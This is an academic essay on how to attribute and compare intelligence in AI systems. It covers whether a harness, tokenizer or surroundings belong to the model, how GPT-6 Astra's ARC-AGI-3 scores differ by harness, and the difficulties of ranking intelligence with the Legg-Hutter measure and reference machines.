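The smallest candidate for the system is a mathematical function. Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A model's architecture and weights define a function that takes a list of tokens and scores each token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. The function doesn't take in or produce text itself, so a *tokenizer* first has to cut the user's text into tokens, and a *sampling rule* has to turn the scores into probabilities and pick a token.

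Most people only use a model as part of a larger system. A company that offers a model to the public puts it in a harness that stores the conversation, adds instructions the user doesn't see and may filter the replies. The model may also have tools, such as a search engine, and users may correct its mistakes.

| Subject | What it includes | Something it might do |
|---|---|---|
| The function | Architecture and weights | Give "Paris" the highest score after "The capital of France is" |
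| The function with tokenizer and sampling rule | Also the means of reading and writing text | Answer "Paris" in nine attempts out of ten |
| The model in its harness | Also stored conversation, hidden instructions and filters | Use in the evening what a user told it in the morning |
| The model with tools and users | Also search engines, calculators and people | Find out today's price of copper |

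Whether a machine has an ability can depend on what we count as part of the system. A small model failed 29 arithmetic problems when it always chose the most likely token, but solved them when its choices varied. The function was the same both times, and only the sampling rule changed. Likewise, a function can produce harmful answers even if a perfect content filter blocks them all, so the function has an ability that the function and filter together lack.

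Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function. They rely on a general rule, the *fixed-point* convention, which says that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in all their evaluations. Whatever testers vary is a background condition. Testers often change the prompt, the sampling rule and the filters while keeping the weights. They rarely ask what a model can do on one particular set of chips, so Harding and Sharadin leave the hardware out of the description too. When the software around a model becomes very elaborate, for example when it chains together many calls to the model, they would rather call the whole thing a new model.

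The tokenizer is hard to classify. Developers train a model with one tokenizer, so it seems to belong to the model as much as the weights do. But researchers found that splitting the text differently improved results on a set of abstract puzzles, and Harding and Sharadin count the tokenizer as a background condition because testers sometimes vary it. That seems to imply that the tokenizer was part of the model until somebody tried changing it, although the machine was the same before and after. Harding and Sharadin can accept this, since they regard the boundary as largely a matter of convenience. Their rule makes clear what a name like "GPT-4" refers to in a test report, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence belongs to the function or to something bigger, if there is a fact about that.

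### Otto, Notto and Wotto

Barack and Jaegle think there is such a fact. Their thesis of *extended intelligence* is that intelligence belongs to an agent in its context, never to the agent alone. They argue for it with an example about three men, adapted from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers.

Otto, Notto and Wotto all have Alzheimer's disease. Otto has to get from his Manhattan hotel to the Metropolitan Museum. He turns at random, avoids the traffic and the river, and eventually arrives because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto makes a similar trip with a notebook of directions and arrives much faster and more often. Wotto goes for a walk in the woods and loses his phone. With no grid, he can only wander. He might eventually stumble on his car, so he differs from Otto only in degree, but Barack and Jaegle set the threshold so that Otto counts as able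 to navigate and Wotto doesn't.

They use their claim that no system can be its own fink as a test for what has the ability in each case. If the proposed subject would itself prevent the response when the trigger occurs, then either it doesn't have the disposition or we have picked the wrong subject.

Barack and Jaegle first try the test on a simple circuit with a battery, a wire and a socket. The circuit is disposed to light a bulb that someone screws in. The three parts give six smaller combinations, such as the battery and the wire without the socket, and none of these would light a bulb. So the disposition belongs to all three parts together, which form the smallest system that passes. Wotto fails the test in the woods. They think every agent fails it when considered alone, because an agent always needs something in its surroundings. Otto needs at least the street grid, so the system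 that can navigate is Otto-in-Manhattan.

One step here is doubtful, because in Barack and Jaegle's proof that no system can be its own fink, the obstacle is a *part* of the system, and the lack of a street grid is not a part of Wotto. They reply to a related worry by saying that a fink need not do anything, since a lack of oxygen can stop someone from staying awake after a cup of coffee. That seems true, but the oxygen is missing from the room, so the example shows that surroundings can block a disposition, as the glass in packing material already did, and not that the sleeper is blocking his own.

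They also raise an objection that they call profound. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but the carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. Why, then, should the street grid be part of what navigates? Their test can't distinguish a system's parts from the outside things it needs, because the smallest system that passes will contain everything the response requires, including the oxygen Otto needs to navigate.

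Barack and Jaegle add a *specificity condition*. Something in the surroundings belongs to the intelligent system only if the system needs it for this type of task and it isn't present across types of task. Otto needs oxygen to play tennis or do sums as well as to reach the museum, so oxygen isn't part of the system. The street grid helps him find his way but not do sums, so it counts as part of the system. The condition would also exclude Otto, who is present for every task, but they take the agent as given and apply the condition only to the things around him. They don't claim that the test and the condition together are necessary or sufficient for finding the right system.

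### The car and its road

If someone opened the throttle of the parked car in its garage, it would hit the wall. By Barack and Jaegle's test, either the car doesn't have a top speed of 229 km/h, or that top speed belongs to the car on a road, not to the car alone. Neither seems right. If the owner ships the car to an island with only gravel tracks, its top speed stays the same, and she can truthfully quote the figure to a buyer who plans to take the car back to the mainland.

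The alternative is to put the road in the "if" part of the counterfactual. Let $A$ be the agent or the car, $C$ the context, $S$ the trigger and $R$ the response:

$$\text{of } A + C:\; S \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} R \qquad\qquad \text{of } A:\; (S \text{ and } C) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} R$$

On the left, the context is part of the thing that has the disposition. On the right, the agent alone has the disposition, and the context is one of the conditions for showing it. Both give the same result when everything is in place, but they differ when the agent moves. When Otto leaves Manhattan, the left-hand system no longer exists, but it is still true of Otto that he would reach the museum if he were put back.

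This gives a simpler account of the three men. Otto and Wotto might be exactly alike. Both would slowly get around a city with a regular grid, and neither would find his way through a forest. We don't need two bearers of intelligence to explain why one arrives and the other doesn't, just as we don't need two cars to explain why a car is faster on tarmac than in mud.

Barack and Jaegle could say that "the car's top speed" is short for the car's top speed on a certain road. They say much the same about intelligence, that calling an agent intelligent is short for calling it intelligent in the context where it succeeds. They also say they wouldn't mind if someone identified the agent with the agent-in-context. This makes the disagreement smaller than it looked, but the shorthand still gives no reason to include the context in the subject rather than in the "if" clause.

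A third possibility comes from McKitrick's work on *extrinsic* dispositions. A disposition is extrinsic if one of two exact duplicates could have it and the other lack it because their surroundings differ. One of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself hasn't changed. Someone who thinks, as Lewis did, that all dispositions are intrinsic can reply that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain shape, which it still has. But if McKitrick is right, the key can have a disposition that depends on something outside it. We then can't infer that the surroundings are part of a disposition's bearer just because the disposition depends on them, and extended intelligence needs that inference. Barack and Jaegle say they are neutral on how their line between inside and outside relates to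 the one between intrinsic and extrinsic, so they haven't ruled out this possibility.

Both kinds of claim are useful for describing machines. "This model would solve the puzzle if it ran in harness H" is intrinsic, and can be true even if nobody ever builds H. "This model would solve the puzzle if a customer asked it today" is extrinsic. The company that runs the model can make that claim false by changing the harness, even if the weights stay the same.

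The specificity condition does a little better than the test, but its result depends on how we describe the surroundings. A car needs a road for braking and cornering as well as for reaching its top speed, so the road counts as outside the system, like Otto's oxygen. But the car needs a long, flat, straight road only to reach its top speed, so if we describe the road that way, it counts as part of the system.

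The condition also seems to clash with the fixed-point convention. A harness feature that is switched on for every task a model does is part of the model under the convention, but under the specificity condition it is outside the system, like oxygen, unless we had already included it in the agent. This may not matter much in practice, because on either view we can say what the model can do without mentioning the feature. We only need to mention features that somebody adds for a particular task.

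### A billion dollars

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Michael Aird, in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, objects that a billion dollars would greatly increase this ability in him but wouldn't make him more intelligent. Physical strength, charm and powerful friends would also help. So the definition seems to cover power as well as intelligence.

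A commenter replied that the money is part of the state of the world, not part of the agent. Legg and Hutter's formal measure scores one learning algorithm by how well it would do in many environments, each with its own starting conditions. The algorithm brings only its way of reasoning to each environment, not a bank balance. The commenter added that one algorithm could be more charming than another, if it had social skills or could learn them, but not physically stronger.

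Aird accepted that this works for the formal measure, given its assumptions, but pointed out that the informal definition doesn't state those assumptions. He also doubted that the line is so clear for people, whose strength, charm and intelligence all depend on their bodies. How widely something helps doesn't separate intelligence from other advantages either. A billion dollars would have helped almost anybody in any country between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when each American president was born very rarely helps, yet we usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence.

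Aird suggests that intelligence helps an agent choose or develop plans as well as carry them out, while other resources mainly help carry them out. By this distinction, good shoes give Notto more power to reach the museum, but his notebook is closer to intelligence because it helps him choose where to turn. The distinction doesn't match the boundary of the body, since the notebook is closer to intelligence than strong legs are.

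The hard cases are resources that buy planning. If our billionaire hires ten advisers who tell her what to do, her plans improve at once. Aird would say she has exchanged money for something like intelligence. It seems more natural to say that the group of eleven plans well and she is as clever as she was before, since her plans would go back to what they were if the advisers left. We would judge differently if she had spent the money on lessons. The same question applies to a language model that calls a chess program to pick its moves. The two together play well, but the model itself is no better at chess than it was without the program.

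### Intelligence behind a poor channel

Surroundings can also hide an ability. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) begins with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who couldn't speak and relied on speech equipment and on assistants who followed his facial cues. He would have done badly on a conventional intelligence test. Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, and people around her thought she was in a vegetative state until someone realised that she could spell words by blinking. Doctors had assumed the same about Scott Routley until brain scans showed that he could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining things.

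When someone noticed Allatt blinking, she gained a way to communicate, but nobody thinks she became more intelligent. Barack and Jaegle would have to say that the system of Allatt and her interpreter could answer questions that no earlier system could. That is true, but her family wanted to know whether *she* could understand them.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore separate the task from the *interface*, which presents the task to the subject and carries back the answers. Everyone should get the same task, through an interface that suits them. A fair interface must not add or hide information about the task. For example, it may show an anagram in large print but may not mark the first letter of the answer in red. One way to make this rule exact is to require that each version of a question correspond to just one version in any other interface. They recognise that this isn't quite enough,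 because putting the question into a cipher would satisfy the requirement but give the subject a great deal of extra work.

They then define the score on a universal test as the best score over all the permitted configurations:

$$U(\pi) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \text{score}(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the subject and $\theta$ is a configuration from the set $\Theta$, which fixes settings such as how long each question stays visible, how long the subject has to reply, and how much detail the signal shows. If someone scores 12 per cent when each question is visible for one second and 85 per cent when it is visible for ten, the score is 85 per cent. The full version also lets the length of testing grow without limit.

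This is right only if speed isn't part of the ability. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could note the positions of nine numerals shown on a screen for 60 milliseconds, when many people struggle to catch even one. People would do well if the numerals stayed up for a minute, but that would be a different test. So before looking for the best interface, we have to say which features belong to the task. The search for the best configuration has taken decades with some animals, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also admit that a tester can never be sure of having found it.

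### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, published two very different scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The test was a set of unfamiliar games that the Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how many moves it needs compared with human players.

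According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. The *Standard* harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve the game and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work.

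The two famous scores also differ in how much reasoning the Foundation asked the model to do. The full results, in per cent, allow a cleaner comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
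| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's figures come from single runs, so each may be off by a fair amount. For example, Astra oddly did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. But the Adapter is ahead by at least 35 points in every row, which is hard to explain by chance.

We can't divide the credit between the model and the harness, because the effects of the reasoning setting and the harness depend on each other. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the Adapter.

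The scores support two conclusions about how Astra would do on a new game of this kind. It would score about 63 per cent through a minimal interface, at maximum effort and with only its own notes to rely on between moves. It would score nearly 100 per cent at high effort if its earlier reasoning stayed available. Both can be true of the same weights, just as the same car would reach 229 km/h in still air and 205 km/h into a headwind.

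The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* separates the system from the model more sharply, concluding that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent while the product on sale is a model. This is a fair warning to buyers, but 62.7 per cent is also the score of an assembled system, because the bare function can't play a game at all. In the Standard harness, Astra is rather like Notto, who forgets his own thinking and depends on what he wrote down.

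The Foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's models the same interface. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web, which admitted that its own coverage had done this, explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and so should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent. The Foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, without help from features built for it.

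OpenAI had already argued that a generic harness can be unfair even though it is the same for everyone. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. When its researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it had an obvious interest in them, but the Foundation's later results for Astra point the same way.

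The higher score is the better measure of what Astra can do under Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule, because keeping a model's own reasoning adds no information about the game. The people who set the human baseline also remembered what they had just been thinking, but they had no scratch pad, so neither harness quite reproduces their situation. The rule leads to a different conclusion if we count managing one's own memory as part of the task. The Foundation seems to favor this view, since it leaves the model to decide what to keep in its notes.

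Some harnesses do add information. Before Astra, testers tried a hand-made harness with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that it scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness builders knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill at the first game evidently came from the people who wrote the harness. The Foundation kept such software off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not theirs. Noqta reports that Chollet would forbid harnesses made to solve the benchmark and permit general settings that any customer can use. This is close to the specificity condition. Help available for every task can be treated as part of the background, but if the help is made for one task, the result belongs jointly to the model and whoever provided the help.

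Tools that the model makes for itself are harder to classify as part of the system or its surroundings. The Foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The Foundation describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such programs. But if we deleted the programs and started again, Astra could presumably write new ones, so the ability to produce them seems to be its own, given a computer to run them on.

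At the end of October 2026, EconoTimes still gave the same two figures. They apply to that version of the model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. Other developers have built harnesses for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95 per cent with its harness, and The Next Web reports that the model finished every level with one from the chip company Nvidia. If those results hold up, the 32-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the official measure almost disappears when each model has a harness that suits it. That wouldn't show that the two are equally able, because a test can't measure the difference between them when both score nearly 100 per cent.

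## Ranking systems by what they would do

Even a test that could separate Astra from Opus 5, with the best harness for each, would only show which is better at one family of games. Calling one model more intelligent than another seems to be a broader claim. To support it, we would have to know how each model would do at many kinds of task, and then combine those results into one overall comparison.

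### Profiles and weights

We can treat each system as a *profile* of how well it would do at each kind of task in some set, even if no one ever gives it those tasks. Suppose model A would solve 90 per cent of one kind of problem and 30 per cent of another, model B would solve 60 and 70 per cent, and model C would solve 95 and 40 per cent. C ranks above A however much we care about each kind, because it would do better at both. In general, one system *dominates* another if it would do at least as well at every kind of task and better at one or more.

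Neither A nor B dominates the other. Dominance gives only a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs unranked, so to rank A against B we have to say how much each kind of problem counts. If the first kind carries a share $w$ of the weight and the second carries the rest, A comes out ahead when

$$90w + 30(1-w) > 60w + 70(1-w), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w > \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the tasks are divided into kinds. With two kinds, B leads by 65 to 60. Suppose the first kind is then split into algebra and geometry, and A would solve 90 per cent of each and B 60 per cent. With equal weights for all three kinds, A leads by 70 to 63, although neither model has changed. Barack and Jaegle doubt that there is a principled way to count tasks, because two people may describe the same task differently, and one mathematical description may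 fit two different tasks.

An average also lets strength at one task make up for weakness at another. In an example from Barack and Jaegle, one agent scores 1 on one task and 0 on another, while a second agent scores 0.5 on both. Both agents average 0.5. Multiplying the scores instead would give the first agent 0 and the second 0.25.

Dominance avoids all these choices, but it becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If two systems were equally likely to be ahead on each task, independently of the other tasks, one would dominate the other across ten tasks in only about one in 500 comparisons. Real results are less independent than this, because a model that is better at algebra is usually better at geometry too.

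### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the longest list of tasks they thought reasonable and supplied weights for all of them. Their measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$. An agent is anything that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An *environment* $\mu$ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and gets a dollar if it is right. The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

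The term $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. With two fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head would be right half the time. If both coins always landed heads, it would never be right, but an agent that kept count of the results would soon change its guess.

The remaining term, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, is the weight. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts as much as 1,024 environments that take 20. The environments can't all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation of what one has seen. For example, someone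 who reads 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a polynomial can produce those four numbers and then 58.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of measures by allowing any non-negative weights. The comparison of A and B belongs to this family, with two environments instead of infinitely many.

The measure is counterfactual because each $V$ describes the reward an agent would get if it started in a certain environment. No agent will enter more than a few of these environments, and its actual record doesn't appear in the formula, so luck adds little to its score. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to banknotes one at a time and hands each over if the player says yes. Unknown to the player, he will shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th note. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. But an environment where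 saying yes always wins the note has a shorter description than one with an exception at the 13th, so it has more weight, and the dim player does badly there.

A ranking also needs weights for early and late rewards. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the explorer has a total of 36 and the other agent has 90. The explorer doesn't catch up until round 640. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by requiring the total reward in each environment to be at most 1, so each environment has its own balance of early and late rewards.

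They also work out roughly where some agents would rank. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation, usually repeats the best one, and occasionally tries something at random. Deep Blue would get a lot of reward in the chess environment, but almost none in the many easy environments where the simple learner would pick up the pattern. This ranking seems right for general intelligence, though it also shows how much the score depends on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet almost the whole score comes from performance in the rest. The paper proposes comparing agents directly instead of scoring them.

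Like Chollet's measure, this one depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It also assumes that the agent's goal is to collect reward. A highly intelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would score badly wherever collecting reward didn't help it make them.

### Choosing the reference machine

The reference machine can be any universal Turing machine. Different machines are like different programming languages, and an environment with a short description in one may need a longer description in another. This matters little for complexity itself, because one machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits.

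The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking, because each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. Suppose the two kinds of problem we set A and B are environments. If they are equally complex, B leads by 65 to 60. On a machine where the first has a description one bit shorter than the second, the first gets two thirds of the weight, and A leads by 70 to 63.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a much more extreme result about the measure that Hutter helped invent. It describes an environment where one first action leads to full reward forever and the other leads to none. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Any agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. The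 machine is still universal, and it can run everything an ordinary machine can with about ten extra bits per program, which is a small difference by the usual standard for comparing machines.

A similar method can favour any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing. We give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the agent we favour would do, and permanently stops giving rewards once it does anything else. The favoured agent's score can then be as close as we like to the maximum. The method can also give the best agents low scores. *AIXI* is an idealised agent, which no computer could run, that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under weights of this kind. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI has the maximum score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. If it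 uses a different machine, its score can be close to zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Dominance doesn't help here, because they also prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If one agent would do better than another in some environment, the two must act differently at some point in it. Another environment brings both agents to the same point, then rewards the second agent's action forever and gives the first agent nothing. The ranking of agents over all computable environments therefore comes entirely from the weights.

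It is hard to find a rule that excludes such strange machines, though a defender of the measure can say that nobody would choose one, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine would still leave us to choose the standard, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Legg and Hutter suggested the universal machine with the fewest internal states, which is definite but has no obvious connection with intelligence. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averages that include all universal machines lead to the same class of weightings as single machines.

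The problem is less serious when people use such weights to predict a sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the choice of machine stops mattering as the sequence gets longer, because the data outweigh it. Data can't correct a ranking in this way, because we fix its weights before any agent acts. So under Legg and Hutter's measure, one model can be more intelligent than another only relative to a reference machine.

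### Fred and George

Barack and Jaegle think no choice of weights would give a general ranking. If intelligence belongs to an agent in its context, two agents in different contexts have nothing in common to rank them by. They call intelligence *incommensurable* across agents and illustrate this with an example of two toolmakers.

Fred is a master axe-maker in the Old Stone Age who has invented new techniques after years of apprenticeship and experiment. George lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated factory, which would keep running, only slightly less efficiently, if he stopped paying attention. Fred seems more intelligent, even though George produces far better tools with much less effort and would do far better on a modern aptitude test.

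Barack and Jaegle argue that Fred's success depended on his world as well as on him, so we can't settle the matter by imagining that he and George both grew up in George's world, where Fred might now be running the company. Fred's family could get him an apprenticeship, and he was willing to obey a master without question for years. His tolerance of failure might still help him in the year 3000, but his obedience might hold him back.

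This is a good reason not to infer how Fred would do in one world from his success in another, but it leaves open whether there is a fact about how he would do there. If there is such a fact, each man has a profile with one entry for each world, and Fred might do better in both. If each man would do better in his own world, we need weights to rank them, as we did for A and B. The argument would then support a partial order rather than no order.

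Barack and Jaegle could answer that changing the context often changes the agent too, and that a Fred who grew up among robots would hardly be the same Fred. This is plausible for people, whose upbringing shapes their abilities. It is less convincing for a trained network, because we can change everything around it without changing its weights.

They do allow comparisons on a chosen measure, such as how often Otto reaches the museum with and without a notebook. They regard a large set of AI tests as one more specific task, getting a high total on those tests. So they would accept that one model beats another at a given set of tests under given conditions, but not that it is more intelligent in general. They advise testers who care about performance in the human world to make the tasks and conditions resemble those that people face.

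### Comparison without measurement

A ranking doesn't need a number for each system. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that comparison is more fundamental than measurement. If we can measure a property, we can compare any two things that have it. But being able to compare things doesn't mean we can measure them, because some pairs may be unranked or the property may have no natural unit. We can say that one system is more intelligent than another without knowing what "twice as intelligent" would mean.

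Wang applies this to NARS, a system he designed to keep adapting when it is short of knowledge and computing resources. Other things being equal, a version with more rules of inference is more intelligent. Another change might speed up some tasks and slow down others, and he says the resulting versions have different "personalities" but roughly the same level of intelligence. He expects only a partial order among the versions.

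Wang would still allow a kind of IQ. A system's IQ would be the percentage of the systems compared with it that are less intelligent, so a system that beats 60 of 80 rivals would have an IQ of 75. If 40 stronger systems then appeared, it would beat 60 of 120 and its IQ would fall to 50, even though it hadn't changed. He accepts that the number is temporary. Unranked pairs make it harder to interpret. If a system ranked above three of ten rivals and below two, and was unranked against the other five, its IQ would be 30 even though only two rivals ranked above it.

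Wang also says that we cannot compare the intelligence of systems whose builders had very different ideas of what intelligence is, such as copying the brain or solving hard practical problems. This seems too strong. The builders' aims may make it unfair to call one project a failure by the standards of the other, but they don't affect what either machine would do, and we can apply one definition to both. Wang's own definition, much like Chollet's, is based on how skill grows with experience, and would often rank systems differently from a test of present skill. The sentence "this model is more intelligent than that one" is therefore incomplete until we say which definition we are using, and even then some pairs may be impossible to rank.

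### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues against the *linear model*, which places every intelligent being somewhere on a single scale. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and treats intelligence as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no single right way to weight different tasks. Someone could list all the types of task, weight them, and give a system a general intelligence of 3.56 on Model X, but there would always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gave a very different result.

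They call typical human intelligence *familiar* and other patterns more or less *strange*. AI is likely to be strange, with superhuman ability in some areas and mistakes that few people would make in others. We are used to judging a whole person from a small sample of behaviour, which works to some extent because human abilities follow a familiar pattern. In a strange intelligence, one strength or weakness may be a very poor guide to the others. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't show that an image classifier lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that we lack it. Likewise, a machine's high IQ score is poor evidence that it has the other abilities a person with that score might have.

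The choice of environments can also be unfair. A language model achieves nothing on a server in the desert with no power supply, but people also do badly at the bottom of the sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that favouring the environments that suit us would be anthropocentric, and that any attempt to find an unbiased set would produce several equally arbitrary mixtures.

However, they also say that chess machines are much more limited than people by almost any plausible standard. This suggests a way to keep some rankings without choosing exact weights. We could call one system more intelligent than another if it scores higher on every reasonable set of weights. If the reasonable weights for the first kind of problem run from 60 to 80 per cent, A is ahead of B throughout, by 66 to 64 at 60 per cent and by 78 to 62 at 80 per cent. If they run from 50 to 80 per cent, neither is more intelligent.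 People who disagree about which weights are reasonable can still agree about A and B, because the order often stays the same across a wide range of weights.

Chen (2026) is more optimistic. *On the universal definition of intelligence* looks for one definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and machines. Chen judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. By these criteria, a definition can be better than its rivals without being the only correct one. For example, zoologists were right to stop counting whales as fish, even though "fish" had once covered most sea animals. Chen proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict accurately and benefit from one's predictions.

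Some definitions are more useful than others, which answers the complaint that every definition is arbitrary. But if one machine predicts better and another uses its predictions better, we still have to weigh the two abilities against each other. Carnap concluded that "probability" covered two different concepts and that no broader concept included both. The same could be true of "intelligence".

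### Who decides which problems count

If the weights don't come from nature, perhaps they come from the person judging. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) holds that being intelligent, in the everyday sense, means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the person judging thinks are worth solving.

He relies on research by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95 per cent of the children have parasitic illnesses. Many of the children know which herbal medicines to use. This knowledge did not correlate with their scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with their scores on a test of English vocabulary. Many families there put little value on formal schooling, and some people won't take a studious child as an apprentice.

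Curry imagines a girl in Usenge whose uncle calls her smart, while a visiting teacher from California considers her unintelligent. He thinks both are right, because she is intelligent relative to her uncle's idea of an intelligent person and unintelligent relative to the teacher's. Her dispositions are as real as the fragility of a glass, and they are the same whoever is judging. The uncle and the teacher give different weights to the dispositions in her profile.

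Curry thinks every conception of intelligence has to be about solving intellectual problems better than others do, so "intelligent" couldn't mean "tall". The uncle and the teacher would also agree on some comparisons. If the girl's cousin knew less than she did about both herbs and English, both would judge him less intelligent, as far as those problems went.

The account fits ordinary speech well, but it makes a boast about an AI model easy to defend. A company that thinks only programming problems are worth solving could truthfully call its model the most intelligent in the world, relative to its own idea of intelligence. A hospital that wanted a model to read scans would learn almost nothing from this. It would need to know which problems the company counted, and how the model would do on the problems that matter to the hospital. The hospital could also argue that the company's list was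 too narrow, but on Curry's account both are already right, so it is hard to say what they would be arguing about.

### Far ahead without a single scale

People who deny that intelligence is a single quantity can still think that some systems are far more intelligent than others. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this view. It grants that intelligence isn't one-dimensional and that more of it may not always bring more power. But it points to the clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and argues that a similar gap could open between artificial systems and humans.

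The two claims are consistent. Humans don't dominate chimpanzees, since the chimpanzee Ayumu could remember a briefly flashed set of numerals better than most people. But suppose a list has 100 kinds of task, and the chimpanzee would score 90 to our 40 on remembering numerals and 5 to our 95 on each of the others. With equal weights, the numerals task would carry 1 per cent of the total, and it would have to carry more than 64 per cent for the chimpanzee to come out ahead. To reverse the order of A and B, we only had to move from 50 to 57 per cent. One system can therefore be far ahead of another in the sense that only very lopsided weights would reverse their order, even if we have no unit for measuring how far.

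Whether any machine will be that far ahead of us depends on the profiles of machines that nobody has built yet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think machines are more likely to keep combining superhuman strengths with weaknesses than to outperform us at virtually everything. But a machine with a few such weaknesses could still be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees, since we are far ahead of them even though the chimpanzee Ayumu is better than us at numerals.

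## Estimating ability from test results

A profile lists how well a system would do at each kind of task, but nobody can set every task of even one kind. Testers have to generalise from a limited number of results, often to problems that are harder than those in the test or that no one has thought of yet. Researchers take a benchmark to represent a task or an ability, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes this in its definition. Whether the results represent the ability depends on how success on one problem is related to success on others. Psychologists have studied this relation in people since at least the 1930s, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

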